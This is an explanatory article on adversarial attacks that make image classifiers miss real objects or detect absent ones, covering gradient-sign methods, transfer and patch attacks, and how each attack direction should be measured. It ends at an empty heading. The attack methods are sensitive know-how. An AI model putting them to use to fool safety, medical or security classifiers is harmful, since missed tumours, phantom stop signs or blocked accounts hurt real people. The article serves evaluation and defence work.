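# Adversarial false positives and false negatives in image classification

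## What false positive and false negative attacks are

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a class, such as stop sign or no stop sign, tumour or healthy tissue, the passport holder's face or somebody else's. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Researchers have known since 2013 that deliberately altering a picture can make such a network misclassify it, often with a change too slight for a human to notice. They call the altered pictures adversarial examples. An attacker can hide something that is there (a false negative) or make the classifier find something that is not (a false positive). The two errors usually harm different people.

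The positive class is the one the system is meant to find. For a car's stop-sign detector, a picture with a stop sign in it is a positive, and any other picture, such as one of a speed-limit sign, a hedge or an empty road, is a negative. The positive class can be something bad, such as cancer in a mammogram. Which class counts as positive is a convention that varies between applications.

The network computes a score for each image, and the designers choose a threshold above which the system reports a positive. A stop-sign detector produces a false positive, or false alarm, when a speed-limit sign scores above the threshold, and a false negative, or miss, when a real stop sign scores below it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Face recognition engineers commonly choose a threshold that keeps the false positive rate under a ceiling such as 1 percent, and *StyleAT*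 (2026), a study of attacks on face recognition, follows this practice.

A false positive attack makes a classifier detect something that isn't there. For example, a self-driving car might brake for a stop sign that doesn't exist. A false negative attack, which many authors call evasion, makes the classifier miss something that is there, so the car might miss a real stop sign and drive through the junction.

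### The term "adversarial falsification"

*Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017), a survey of attacks on deep neural networks, defines a false positive attack as one that generates a negative sample which the classifier takes for a positive one (a Type I error in statistics). A false negative attack generates a positive sample which the classifier takes for a negative one (a Type II error). The term for the choice between the two, "adversarial falsification", comes from the same survey. It is one of four attributes the survey uses to describe an attacker, along with what the attacker knows, whether the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, and whether the attack runs once or in many rounds. In the verification of software and control systems, "falsification" instead means searching for a counterexample that makes a system violate its specification.

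In their main table of attack papers, Yuan and colleagues classified seventeen as false negative attacks and one as a false positive attack. The false positive attack, by Nguyen and colleagues, used an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates images at random and keeps the variants that score best. It produced patterns that are meaningless to humans but that a network assigned to a familiar class with at least 99.6 percent confidence.

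The ratio of seventeen to one is weaker evidence about attackers than it seems. Most of those papers studied attacks on classifiers with many classes, where false positives and false negatives are clearly defined only once one class has been chosen as the positive one. In the best-known example, a network labels a slightly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon, which is a false negative for a panda detector and a false positive for a gibbon detector. Under the survey's working rule, a picture that a human can still recognise but the network cannot is a false negative, whatever label the network gives it, so nearly every attack counts as a false negative.

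Later papers adopted the term with little change. *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies it to the image classifier of a self-driving car, and *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) applies it to radio signals. Other papers use different names for the same pair of attacks. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (2018) borrows its terms from statistics. In its Type I attacks, the image visibly changes into something else while the classifier's answer stays the same. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026), which covers intrusion detectors for the data network inside a car, uses the names "false alarm" and "missing" attacks.

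### Integrity and availability

Security researchers already had a related pair of terms, integrity attacks and availability attacks. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) illustrated them with a program that watches network traffic for break-ins. An integrity attack causes false negatives by getting intrusions through as normal traffic. An availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes effectively unusable, and the administrator may switch it off. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) linked availability attacks more closely to false positives, writing that they cause denial of service "usually via false positives". Their example was an unscrupulous merchant who gets the customers of a competitor's web store blocked as intruders. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*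 (2010) calls an attack that raises the false negative rate an integrity attack and one that raises the false positive rate an availability attack.

That equation does not hold in general. One reason is that a single false alarm can do all the damage an attacker wants, such as making one car brake hard on a motorway, while the detector remains usable for everyone else. *FRAME* (2025), a scheme for assessing the risks of attacks on machine learning, classifies an incorrect output on one particular input as a loss of integrity and incorrect outputs on all inputs as a loss of availability, regardless of the direction of the error. Yuan and colleagues likewise treat an increase in either type of error as a loss of integrity.

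A second difficulty is that whether an integrity or availability violation counts as a false positive or a false negative depends on what the system is looking for. Barreno's group always treated the malicious class as positive. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) defines the violations by their consequences instead. Integrity fails when the adversary gains access to whatever the classifier protects, and availability fails when legitimate users lose access to it. For a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face, the positive is a match, so a thief gets in through a false positive and the owner is locked out by a false negative. This is the reverse of the spam filter.

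Floods of false alarms still deserve their own name. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) points out that a security system may delete important data in response to a false alarm, and that a steady stream of false alarms degrades its performance. Researchers were slow to study this problem. As late as 2014, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* described availability attacks on a finished classifier, as opposed to attacks on its training, as "not currently considered to be of interest".

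### How an attacker computes the change

The score is a function of the pixel values, so it has a gradient, which gives the rate at which the score rises as each pixel gets brighter. An attacker who wants a false positive brightens the pixels with positive gradient values and darkens those with negative ones, while an attacker who wants a false negative does the reverse. In most studies, neither may change any pixel by more than a set amount, called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon).

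The linear case shows how much this achieves. Suppose the score is

s(x) = w·x + b,

where x is the list of n pixel values, w holds one weight per pixel and b is a constant. Adding a perturbation η to the image changes the score by w·η. The constant drops out, and so does the image itself. Pixel i can contribute at most ε|wᵢ| to the change, and it contributes exactly that much if the attacker sets ηᵢ to +ε where the weight is positive and to −ε where it is negative. The largest possible rise is therefore

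ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·m·n,

where m is the mean absolute weight. Flip every sign in η and the score falls by the same amount. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave this derivation, and what they drew from it is that the budget per pixel stays fixed while the total grows with the number of pixels.

For example, an image of 100 by 100 pixels has n = 10,000. Suppose the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and ε is 0.03 on a scale from black at 0 to white at 1, or about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital photograph. The average pixel then contributes 0.0003 to the change in the score, and all the pixels together contribute 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3. Random noise of the same strength has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size and a coin toss decides the direction of each pixel's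 change, the score typically changes by 0.03, a hundredth of the change the attack produces.

With the threshold at 0, an attacker who can shift the score by 3 units can lower a stop sign's score from 2.5 to −0.5, so the car misses it, or raise a speed-limit sign's score from −2.5 to 0.5, so the car mistakes it for a stop sign. For small changes, the two attacks are the same computation with the sign reversed, though the symmetry is exact only if no pixel is too close to black or white to change by the full amount. The difference between them comes from the application. Suppose the engineers raise the threshold to 1 to reduce phantom stops, without changing the network. The same attacker can still cause a miss, because the stop sign's score now has to fall by only 1.5, but can no longer cause the false alarm, because the speed-limit sign's score has to rise by 3.5.

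Goodfellow's team tested the linear attack on logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability, using a model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6 percent of the clean images and 99 percent of the images attacked with ε = 0.25. People can still read the altered digits easily at this ε because nearly all the pixels are either ink or blank paper. The test included both digits, so the attack must have worked almost every time in either direction.

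A deep network's score is not linear in the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed to proceed as if it were, at least near the image, and called the result the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

J is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is, which training tries to reduce. θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. A step that raises the loss lowers the score of a stop sign image and raises the score of any other image, so the same formula works for both false negatives and false positives. With ε = 0.1, it raised the error rate of a convolutional network, the usual type for images, to 87.15 percent on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Iterative attacks take many shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one. They generally find better perturbations but take more computing time.

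Researchers still dispute why the linear shortcut works so well on nonlinear networks. Many networks are made of many linear pieces joined together, and the linear explanation requires an image and its altered version to lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the function has more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. So in a deep network, the climb and the descent are sure to be symmetric only for the first very small step.

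Measurements support this. *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (2020) describes an attack on a detector of computer-generated pictures, for which "fake" is the positive class. The attack had to alter several times as many pixels to make the detector call half of the real photographs fake as to make it call half of the fakes real. The gap was far wider in the car-network study, where in one setting attempts to cause a miss succeeded 95.4 percent of the time and attempts to cause a false alarm succeeded 0.4 percent of the time. The classifier there was a decision tree working on data messages, so the figures do not carry over to images, but they are a good reason to measure both directions rather than infer one from the other.

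### What the attacker wants and knows

Many classifiers choose among hundreds of classes, and attacks on them can be targeted or untargeted. As Yuan and colleagues use the terms, a targeted attack steers the network to one class that the attacker has picked, while an untargeted attack steers it to any class but the right one. With only two classes, the distinction disappears because there is only one wrong answer. With many classes, it corresponds to the direction of the error. An untargeted attack on a picture of a stop sign attempts to cause a false negative, while a targeted attack that starts from some other picture and aims at "stop sign" attempts to cause a false positive. Untargeted attacks are easier because they have more ways to succeed, so false negatives are probably easier to cause than false positives in these systems, other things being equal.

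"Targeted" has several meanings in this literature. Barreno and colleagues used it in 2010 for an attack on one particular input, such as a single email. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) uses it for an attack on a specific algorithm, and calls an attack that aims at a chosen wrong class "error-specific". Work on images usually calls this last kind of attack "targeted".

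The gradient attack requires the attacker to be able to compute the gradient. In a white-box attack they can, because they know the network's architecture and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only what the system returns for an image, which is a label or perhaps a score. Grey-box attacks fall between the two, and definitions vary. Pauling and colleagues assume the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights, while *StyleAT* assumes the attacker has the model but not the defence around it.

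A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by submitting many slightly different images and watching the score, which takes a large number of queries. The alternative is a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute network, attacks it with full knowledge of how it works, and tries the resulting images on the real target. In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, images made against their original network fooled it 89.4 percent of the time, while images made against a second network, trained to resist such attacks, fooled the original 40.9 percent of the time. The second network misread 19.6 percent of the images made against the original and 17.9 percent of those made against itself, so attacks were no less effective when transferred in that direction. How far such results generalise is unsettled. *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques in Adversarial Image Forensics* (Nowroozi,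 Dehghantanha and colleagues, 2020) reports one group's finding that attacks transfer fully between networks and another's that they do not in the detection of doctored photographs.

Researchers nonetheless run most of their tests in the white-box setting because of Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography that a protection should not depend on keeping its workings secret.

### Attackers who do not need to be subtle

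The budget ε is a more questionable assumption. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) still includes in its definition the requirement that humans cannot perceive the change. Few real attackers have any reason to meet that requirement. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and is more likely to work than any pattern of faint noise. People who restream pay-per-view boxing matches crop the picture or film it off a television, and their viewers put up with it. Spammers who hide their text in images create the images from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

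*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) lists two further methods that are not limited by the perturbation budget: shifting or rotating the image, and guess-and-check, in which the attacker tries likely images until the classifier gets one wrong. Guess-and-check works against every classifier because they all make some mistakes on ordinary images.

The constraints on such attackers depend on which error they want to cause. To cause a false negative, the image normally has to keep its content, because spam that no longer advertises anything is useless to the spammer. An attacker who wants a false positive has no content to preserve and can start from any negative image, even the meaningless patterns that Nguyen's group evolved. Any constraint comes from the people who will see the result. For example, an image meant to get an innocent person's account blocked must look harmless enough for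 that person to keep or share it.

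## How attack success is measured in each direction

The success rate of an attack is a fraction, and papers disagree about its denominator. The directional success rate counts only images of one class that the classifier got right before the attack. It gives the share of those images that the attack flips to the other class. For a stop-sign detector there are two such rates, M for misses and F for false alarms:

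M = (stop signs found before the attack but missed after it) ÷ (stop signs found before the attack)

F = (other pictures rejected before the attack but reported as stop signs after it) ÷ (other pictures rejected before the attack)

*SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on target recognition in radar images, measures success as a share of the inputs the model classified correctly before the attack, then averages the rates over the classes. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), which tests medical imaging models, instead reports the total error rate under attack, which includes mistakes the model would have made anyway. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 stop signs and an attack hides 36 of those 90. The directional success rate is 36 out of 90, or 40 percent, while the total error rate on stop signs is 46 percent. An attack that had no effect would score 0 percent on the first measure and 10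 percent on the second.

The directional rate can also mislead readers who don't know how well the detector performs without an attack. If a detector finds only 10 of the 100 signs and an attack makes it miss 5 of those, the attack's success rate is 50 percent, even though it caused only five extra misses.

Many papers choose the right denominator but pool the two classes. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, attacked only scans that their models had classified correctly. They report that the fast gradient sign method overturned 71 percent of predictions, without separating the cases where it hid disease from those where it invented it. One of their test sets holds 390 chest X-rays with pneumonia and 234 normal ones. If a model had classified all of them correctly, a pooled rate of 71 percent could mean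 that the attack hid every case of pneumonia and made 23 percent of the healthy children look ill, or that it made every healthy child look ill and hid 54 percent of the pneumonia cases.

### Error rates and the ROC curve

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real positives that the classifier reports, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real negatives that it reports. If an attack only adds errors and never corrects one, the directional success rates determine both:

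TPR under attack = TPR × (1 − M)

FPR under attack = FPR + (1 − FPR) × F

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. A deployed system uses one threshold, so it occupies one point on the curve. *Adversarial Attack Type I* places the two attacks on this plot, where a false negative attack pushes the point down and a false positive attack pushes it to the right. The same paper explains that nobody should judge a classifier on one direction alone, because a useless program that answers "stop sign" to every picture is immune to false negative attacks.

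"False positive" has a second meaning in this literature. *RAID* (2020), which describes a detector of adversarial images, treats altered images as the positive class, so a false positive is an unaltered image that the detector flags as adversarial. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska use the term in this sense when they report a false positive rate of 3.0 percent for their defence. That rate does not measure how many healthy patients the diagnostic model classifies as ill.

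### Moving the threshold

Suppose a detector's scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for negatives and on 3 for positives. With the threshold at 1.5, halfway between them, the detector classifies 93.3 percent of the positives and 6.7 percent of the negatives as positive. Suppose also that an attacker can shift any score by 1 unit. A false negative attack on all the positives moves their centre to 2 and lowers the true positive rate to 69.1 percent. A false positive attack on all the negatives moves their centre to 1 and raises the false positive rate to 30.9 percent. The directional success rate is 25.9 percent for both attacks.

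Lowering the threshold to 0.5 restores the detection rate under attack to 93.3 percent, but the detector then raises false alarms on 30.9 percent of negatives without an attack and 69.1 percent under attack.

| Threshold | TPR, no attack | TPR, false negative attack | FPR, no attack | FPR, false positive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 69.1% | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.0 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 15.9% | 50.0% |
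| 0.5 | 99.4% | 93.3% | 30.9% | 69.1% |

Lowering the threshold also changes the attacker's success rates, even with the same attack and network. At a threshold of 0.5, the false negative attack succeeds against 6.1 percent of the positives the detector had found, and the false positive attack succeeds against 55.4 percent of the negatives it had rejected. A paper that tested only the false negative attack could present the lower threshold as a strong defence. A success rate therefore means little without the threshold and the rate in the other direction.

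### When positives are rare

In most applications, what the system is meant to detect is uncommon. If 100 of 10,000 images are positive, a classifier that finds 90 of them and raises 495 false alarms has an accuracy (the share of all images it gets right) of 94.95 percent. The table shows the effect of an attack that succeeds 40 percent of the time in one direction or the other.

| | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy |
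|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 | 495 | 94.95% |
| False negative attack, M = 40% | 46 | 495 | 94.59% |
| False positive attack, F = 40% | 10 | 4,257 | 57.33% |

The false negative attack more than quadruples the misses but lowers accuracy by only about a third of a percentage point. The false positive attack has the same success rate but lowers accuracy so much that the classifier looks broken. This is because it can target 9,405 correctly classified negatives, compared with 90 correctly classified positives for the false negative attack.

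*Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) points out that accuracy treats both errors as equally serious and favours the larger class, sometimes so strongly that a classifier chosen for its accuracy never predicts the rare one. Here a program that always answered "negative" would be 99 percent accurate, which is higher than the classifier's accuracy even before an attack. For this reason, *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) recommends reporting the score of such a naive system beside every result.

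Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report a real case of this effect in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Hyperspectral Imaging Exploiting Spectral-Spatial Dependencies and Multiscale Features*. They attacked networks that label each pixel of a brain surgery image as tumour, normal tissue, blood-rich tissue or background. (Hyperspectral cameras record many wavelengths at each pixel instead of the usual three colours.) The attack was designed to make the networks label tumour as normal tissue, with a perturbation budget of 0.01. Against one network, HybridSN, it left tumour accuracy at 7.98 percent and the other three classes at 100 percent. Overall accuracy was still 96.59 percent, because few of the pixels showed tumour. On a second dataset, of bile duct tissue, the attack left cancer accuracy at a similar 10.31 percent, but overall accuracy was ten points lower, at 86.55 percent, because cancer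 was more common.

Some of the paper's averages for the brain images do not match the underlying figures. For example, the four class accuracies average 77.0 percent, but the paper gives 78.3. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion, which depends on the class accuracies. However, these were measured after the attack, so they also reflect any tumour pixels the network would have missed without it.

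Researchers can avoid the base-rate problem by testing on equal numbers of images from each class. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026), which attacks the components that turn a scan into a sequence of codes, uses 128 images per class in its main tests. On a balanced set, the accuracy of the classifier in the table would fall from 92.5 percent to 74.5 percent under the false negative attack and to 73.5 percent under the false positive attack. Both attacks now look serious, but accuracy alone doesn't show which one took place.

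Splitting the results by direction also means that each success rate is calculated from fewer images. With 128 images, a success rate of 40 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about plus or minus 8 points. The same study also attacks a model that answers questions about scans in words, using only 20 images per dataset, or ten per class. At that size, a single image changes a directional rate by 10 points or more.

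### What a single number leaves out

*Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) used balanced classes, but its accuracy figures still did not show whether the errors were false positives or false negatives. The paper used the fast gradient sign method to attack a detector of images generated by Stable Diffusion. Accuracy fell from 99.8 percent to 44.7 percent at a perturbation budget of 0.01, but was 48.2 percent at 0.03 and 50.9 percent at 0.05, which made the stronger attacks appear less damaging.

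Accuracy recovered only because the detector misclassified fewer natural photographs as the budget grew. The paper treats these photographs as the positive class and reports that the detector recognised 82.8 percent of them at the smallest budget and 95.3 percent at the largest. If the test set was split evenly between the classes, as the paper's accuracy and precision figures suggest, the detector recognised only about 6.5 percent of the generated images at every budget. With generated images as the positive class, as the detector's purpose suggests, the false negative attack succeeded about 93 percent of the time throughout, while the false positive attack's success rate fell from about 17 percent to 5 percent.

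The choice of positive class also affects the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of reported positives that are correct, with the true positive rate. The paper gives an F1 of 0.60 at the smallest budget, but the score is 0.11 when the generated images are treated as the positive class.

The main measure reported for classifiers with many classes is usually *robust accuracy*, which is accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, it averages over large differences between classes. *GF-Score* (2026), which measures robustness class by class, found that "cat" was the weakest class in 13 of 17 models and "automobile" the strongest in 10. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) also lists cat as most vulnerable, along with deer, and describes a training method that improves robustness for these two but slightly reduces it for some of the stronger classes.

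Per-class robust accuracy measures only one direction of attack. The robust accuracy of "cat" shows how often an attacker can make the network misclassify a picture of a cat. To measure how often an attacker can make the network label something else as a cat, we need to count the errors in the other nine classes where the predicted class is "cat". A confusion matrix, which tabulates true classes against predicted ones, contains both numbers.

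The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. For the bell curves above it is 0.983, and either attack lowers it to 0.921. The two attacks produce the same ROC curve because the curve depends only on the distance between the two centres, which each attack shortens from 3 to 2. AUC doesn't show that the threshold of 1.5 falls at a different point on this curve for each attack. The false negative attack results in 69.1 percent detection with 6.7 percent false alarms, while the false positive attack results in 93.3 percent detection with 30.9 percent false alarms. Ferrer and colleagues reject AUC for any system that has to give a yes or no, because it covers all thresholds when users will experience only one. They have the same objection to quoting the false positive rate at a fixed false negative rate if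 the researcher found the threshold on the test data, since nobody can do that in deployment.

### Object detectors

An object detector draws boxes around the objects it finds in a picture and labels each one. Researchers usually grade it by mean average precision (mAP). They count a box as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough, often by at least half of the area that the two boxes cover together. They then average the detector's precision over levels of recall (the true positive rate), over the object classes and often over several overlap requirements. Missed objects, invented objects and slightly misplaced boxes all lower mAP.

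Attacks can lower mean average precision (mAP) without doing harm. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes adversarial patches, printed patterns placed in the scene, that break the box around an object into several smaller ones. None of these overlaps the true box enough to count as a match, so the scoring counts several false positives and one miss, although a car using this detector would still detect something there. Almost all the patch studies the paper compares use mAP.

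*Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (Na, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the direction matters by comparing three attacks on the cameras of a simulated unstaffed shop. A hiding attack makes the system miss a product, a creating attack makes it see one that is not there, and an altering attack makes it take one product for another. When the Faster R-CNN detector was tested on fruit, the hiding and altering attacks both cut mAP from 0.994 to about 0.105, but the hiding attack succeeded 92.2 percent of the time and the altering attack 2.1 percent. The altering patches mostly hid the fruit, which would help someone steal it but would not make an expensive product register as a cheap one.

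The team also tested patches of random noise. These hid the fruit from the same detector 70.4 percent of the time, presumably because they covered part of it, and created false products 2.0 percent of the time. The designed patches raised these rates to 92.2 and 47.3 percent. Hiding succeeded more often, but designing the pattern added about 22 percentage points to hiding and 45 to creating. The team also ran physical tests on another detector, YOLOv5, filming printed patches for 150 frames at a time. The average success rates for snacks were 69.1 percent for hiding, 24.0 percent for creating and 10.1 percent for altering. For fruit they were 77.6, 44.6 and 10.2 percent. These rates are per frame and can differ from system-level success, which measures what the whole system does over many frames.

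The false positive rate is hard to apply to object detection because its denominator is the number of true negatives plus false positives, and an image has no obvious number of places where a detector correctly drew no box. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) uses this standard definition. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) counts false positives per image. Its attack on a radar image detector made the detector miss 41.3 percent of the real objects and raise 1.02 false alarms per image. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists the increase in false positives and the share of objects that disappear as separate measures, along with the drop in mAP. Outside image classification, *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* reports an error count and a success rate for each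 direction, which is especially useful because 96.8 percent of its test messages were harmless.

### From error rates to expected harm

To compare a rise in misses with a rise in false alarms, one has to say how bad each error is. Let p be the share of images that are positive, and let C(miss) and C(alarm) be the costs of the two errors. The expected cost per image is

p × C(miss) × (1 − TPR) + (1 − p) × C(alarm) × FPR.

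With both costs set to 1, this is the ordinary error rate. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) notes that p can be the share expected in deployment, even if the share in the test set is different. A study with balanced classes can therefore still lead to a realistic estimate if it reports the two rates separately.

In the example with 10,000 images, the false negative attack adds 36 misses and the false positive attack adds 3,762 false alarms. The first does more harm only if a miss is more than 104.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss counts as 100 units of harm and a false alarm as 1, total harm rises from 1,495 units without an attack to 5,095 under the false negative attack and 5,257 under the false positive attack. The two attacks are then about equally harmful, despite their very different effects on accuracy. If a miss counts as 1,000 units, total harm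 under the false negative attack is more than three times that under the false positive attack.

This calculation assumes that the attacker alters every image of a class, as someone who controls a camera or a hospital's image archive might. Most attackers alter a few images of their own choosing. For a single altered image that the classifier would otherwise have got right, the expected extra harm is M × C(miss) for an attempt to hide a positive and F × C(alarm) for an attempt to fake one, regardless of how rare positives are. If both success rates are 40 percent and a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, an attempt to hide a positive does 100 times as much expected harm as an attempt to fake one.

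Costs also determine the best threshold. If the classifier outputs a probability q that the image is positive, reporting it is worthwhile when q × C(miss) exceeds (1 − q) × C(alarm), that is, when

q > C(alarm) ÷ (C(alarm) + C(miss)).

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the system should flag any image with more than a 1 percent probability of being positive. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) derives this rule, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) extends it to clinics where the disease is more or less common than in the test data. The rule requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that 1 percent of the images scored at 1 percent are positive. An attack breaks this calibration because some of the images scored at 0.5 percent may now be altered positives, so a threshold that is optimal for ordinary images may not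 be optimal under attack.

*No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes* (Ferrer, 2025) argues that expected cost is better than the alternative metrics for classification in general, but few researchers have adopted it. The *Consequentialist Critique* surveyed papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy dominated outside healthcare, while AUC was more common within it. It also shows that both metrics can be read as averages over an assumed range of costs, so researchers who report either one are making an unstated assumption about costs.

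The practical objection is that the right weight for each kind of error is often unknown. Ferrer and colleagues accept this for systems that recognise speakers by voice, where a miss may matter far more to someone searching recordings for a person than to a bank checking a customer's identity. For attacks, the simplest answer is to publish the success rate in each direction, the threshold and the error rates without an attack, so that users can apply their own weights. The sum also treats harm to different people as interchangeable. A content filter's misses harm the people who see the unsafe images, while its false alarms harm the people whose accounts it blocks, and no choice of weights can settle how much one group's harm should count against the other's.

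## Digits and faces that change while the classifier's answer stays the same

Researchers use "false positive attack" for three different things. In the first, the attacker slightly changes a real negative, such as a speed-limit sign, so that its score rises above the threshold while people still see a speed-limit sign. In the second, the attacker produces an image that means nothing to people but that the classifier confidently assigns to a class. In the third, a content-changing attack, the attacker changes what a real positive shows, for example from a stop sign to a speed-limit sign, while the classifier still reports a stop sign.

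The best-known meaningless images come from Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They attacked LeNet, which reads handwritten digits, and AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Fewer than 50 generations of mutation and selection produced patterns for all ten digits that LeNet classified with at least 99.99 percent confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool when the algorithm mutated individual pixels. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59 percent, although 45 classes reached 99 percent. When the algorithm instead evolved formulas that draw regular patterns, the median reached 88.11 percent after 5,000 generations. Many of these patterns contained a feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. The team also retrained the digit network to recognise such images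 as an extra class, but even after many rounds of retraining, the algorithm still evolved new images that fooled it. Both networks are now mainly of historical interest, so these confidence figures are weak evidence about current networks.

### The conditions for a content-changing attack

*Adversarial Attack Type I*, by Sanli Tang, Xiaolin Huang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, defines the content-changing attack with two classifiers. The attacked classifier is f₁, and f₂ is the judge of what the image really shows, ideally a group of people. Both give the original image x the same label. The attacker then generates an image x′ that satisfies two conditions:

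f₁(x′) = f₁(x) and f₂(x′) ≠ f₂(x).

An ordinary small-change attack does the opposite:

f₁(x′) ≠ f₁(x) and f₂(x′) = f₂(x).

The team's example uses a handwritten 3 and a classifier with 98.64 percent accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A small-change attack adds faint noise to the image, and the classifier labels it an 8 even though people still see a 3. A content-changing attack redraws the digit as an 8, but the classifier still labels it a 3. If 3 is the positive class, the noisy 3 is a false negative and the redrawn digit is a false positive.

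### Unnecessary and missing features

Tang's team explain the two errors by a mismatch between the features that people use and those that the classifier has learned. In their simplest example, every object has three measurements. People tell the classes apart by the first and second, but in the training data the first and third also separate the classes perfectly, and the classifier learns those. The third measurement is an unnecessary feature. An attacker who changes it can flip the classifier's answer without people noticing, which causes a false negative. The second measurement is a missing feature. Changing it can alter the true class without changing the classifier's answer, which causes a false positive.

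A stop-sign detector might rely on a sign's colour and the type of pole but ignore the lettering. It would then miss a stop sign on an unusual pole and accept a red sign with different words on it.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how much of an image can change without affecting a trained network's classification. They built an invertible network, which preserves all the information in an image and can be run backwards to turn an output into a picture. Only part of the output, one number per class, determines the classification. They combined these numbers from one image with the rest of the output from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but received exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A gradient-based version of the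 attack gave approximately the same result on ResNet-152, a standard network that is not built to be invertible.

On MNIST, a separate classifier trained only on the ignored part of the output had a test error of 0.34 percent, slightly lower than the network's own 0.39 percent. Jacobsen's team blame the usual training objective for the network's failure to use this information, because it does not encourage a network to use more features once a few of them predict the labels. To test this, they added a single pixel to each training digit, whose position indicated the digit's class. A standard network trained on these images made no training errors but misclassified 73.8 percent of test digits without the pixel. The team also designed a training objective that discourages the network from leaving information about the class in the unused part of the output. On their invertible network, it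 reduced the error in this test from 57.09 to 34.73 percent.

### An exact example with two spheres

A geometric problem shows how a missing feature affects a classifier. Each point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 0.8 and 1.0, and the classifier has to identify which one. The correct answer depends on the sum of the squares of all 100 coordinates, which is 0.64 on the inner sphere and 1 on the outer one. Tang's team trained a network with only 90 hidden units, so it ignores ten of the 100 coordinates (after a rotation of the axes). After training on 64 million points, its error rate on 100,000 new ones was below 0.01 percent.

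The network does so well because a random point's squared length is spread fairly evenly over the coordinates. The squares of the 90 used coordinates add up to 0.576 on average for inner points and 0.9 for outer points, and few random points are far from these averages. But an attacker can construct an unusual point by starting from an inner point, leaving the 90 used coordinates alone so that the network's answer cannot change, and enlarging the other ten until the point reaches the outer sphere.

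The paper sets each of the ten ignored coordinates to √((1 − 0.8²)/10), or about 0.190. This formula contains a mistake, and the correction here comes from redoing the arithmetic, not from the paper. The ten new squares add 0.36 to the total, which brings it to 1 only if the 90 used coordinates already account for the whole 0.64, meaning that the other ten were zero at the start. For an average inner point the total is 0.576 + 0.36 = 0.936. The point ends up at a radius of 0.967, on neither sphere. The correct value for each ignored coordinate is

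z′ᵢ = √((1 − (z₁² + z₂² + … + z₉₀²)) ÷ 10), for i = 91 to 100.

This is about 0.206 for the average inner point and always gives a total of 1. The argument still holds because the network gives the same answer whatever the ten coordinates are. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues rescale the ignored coordinates correctly in a similar experiment with 500 dimensions in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

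### Attacking through a latent space

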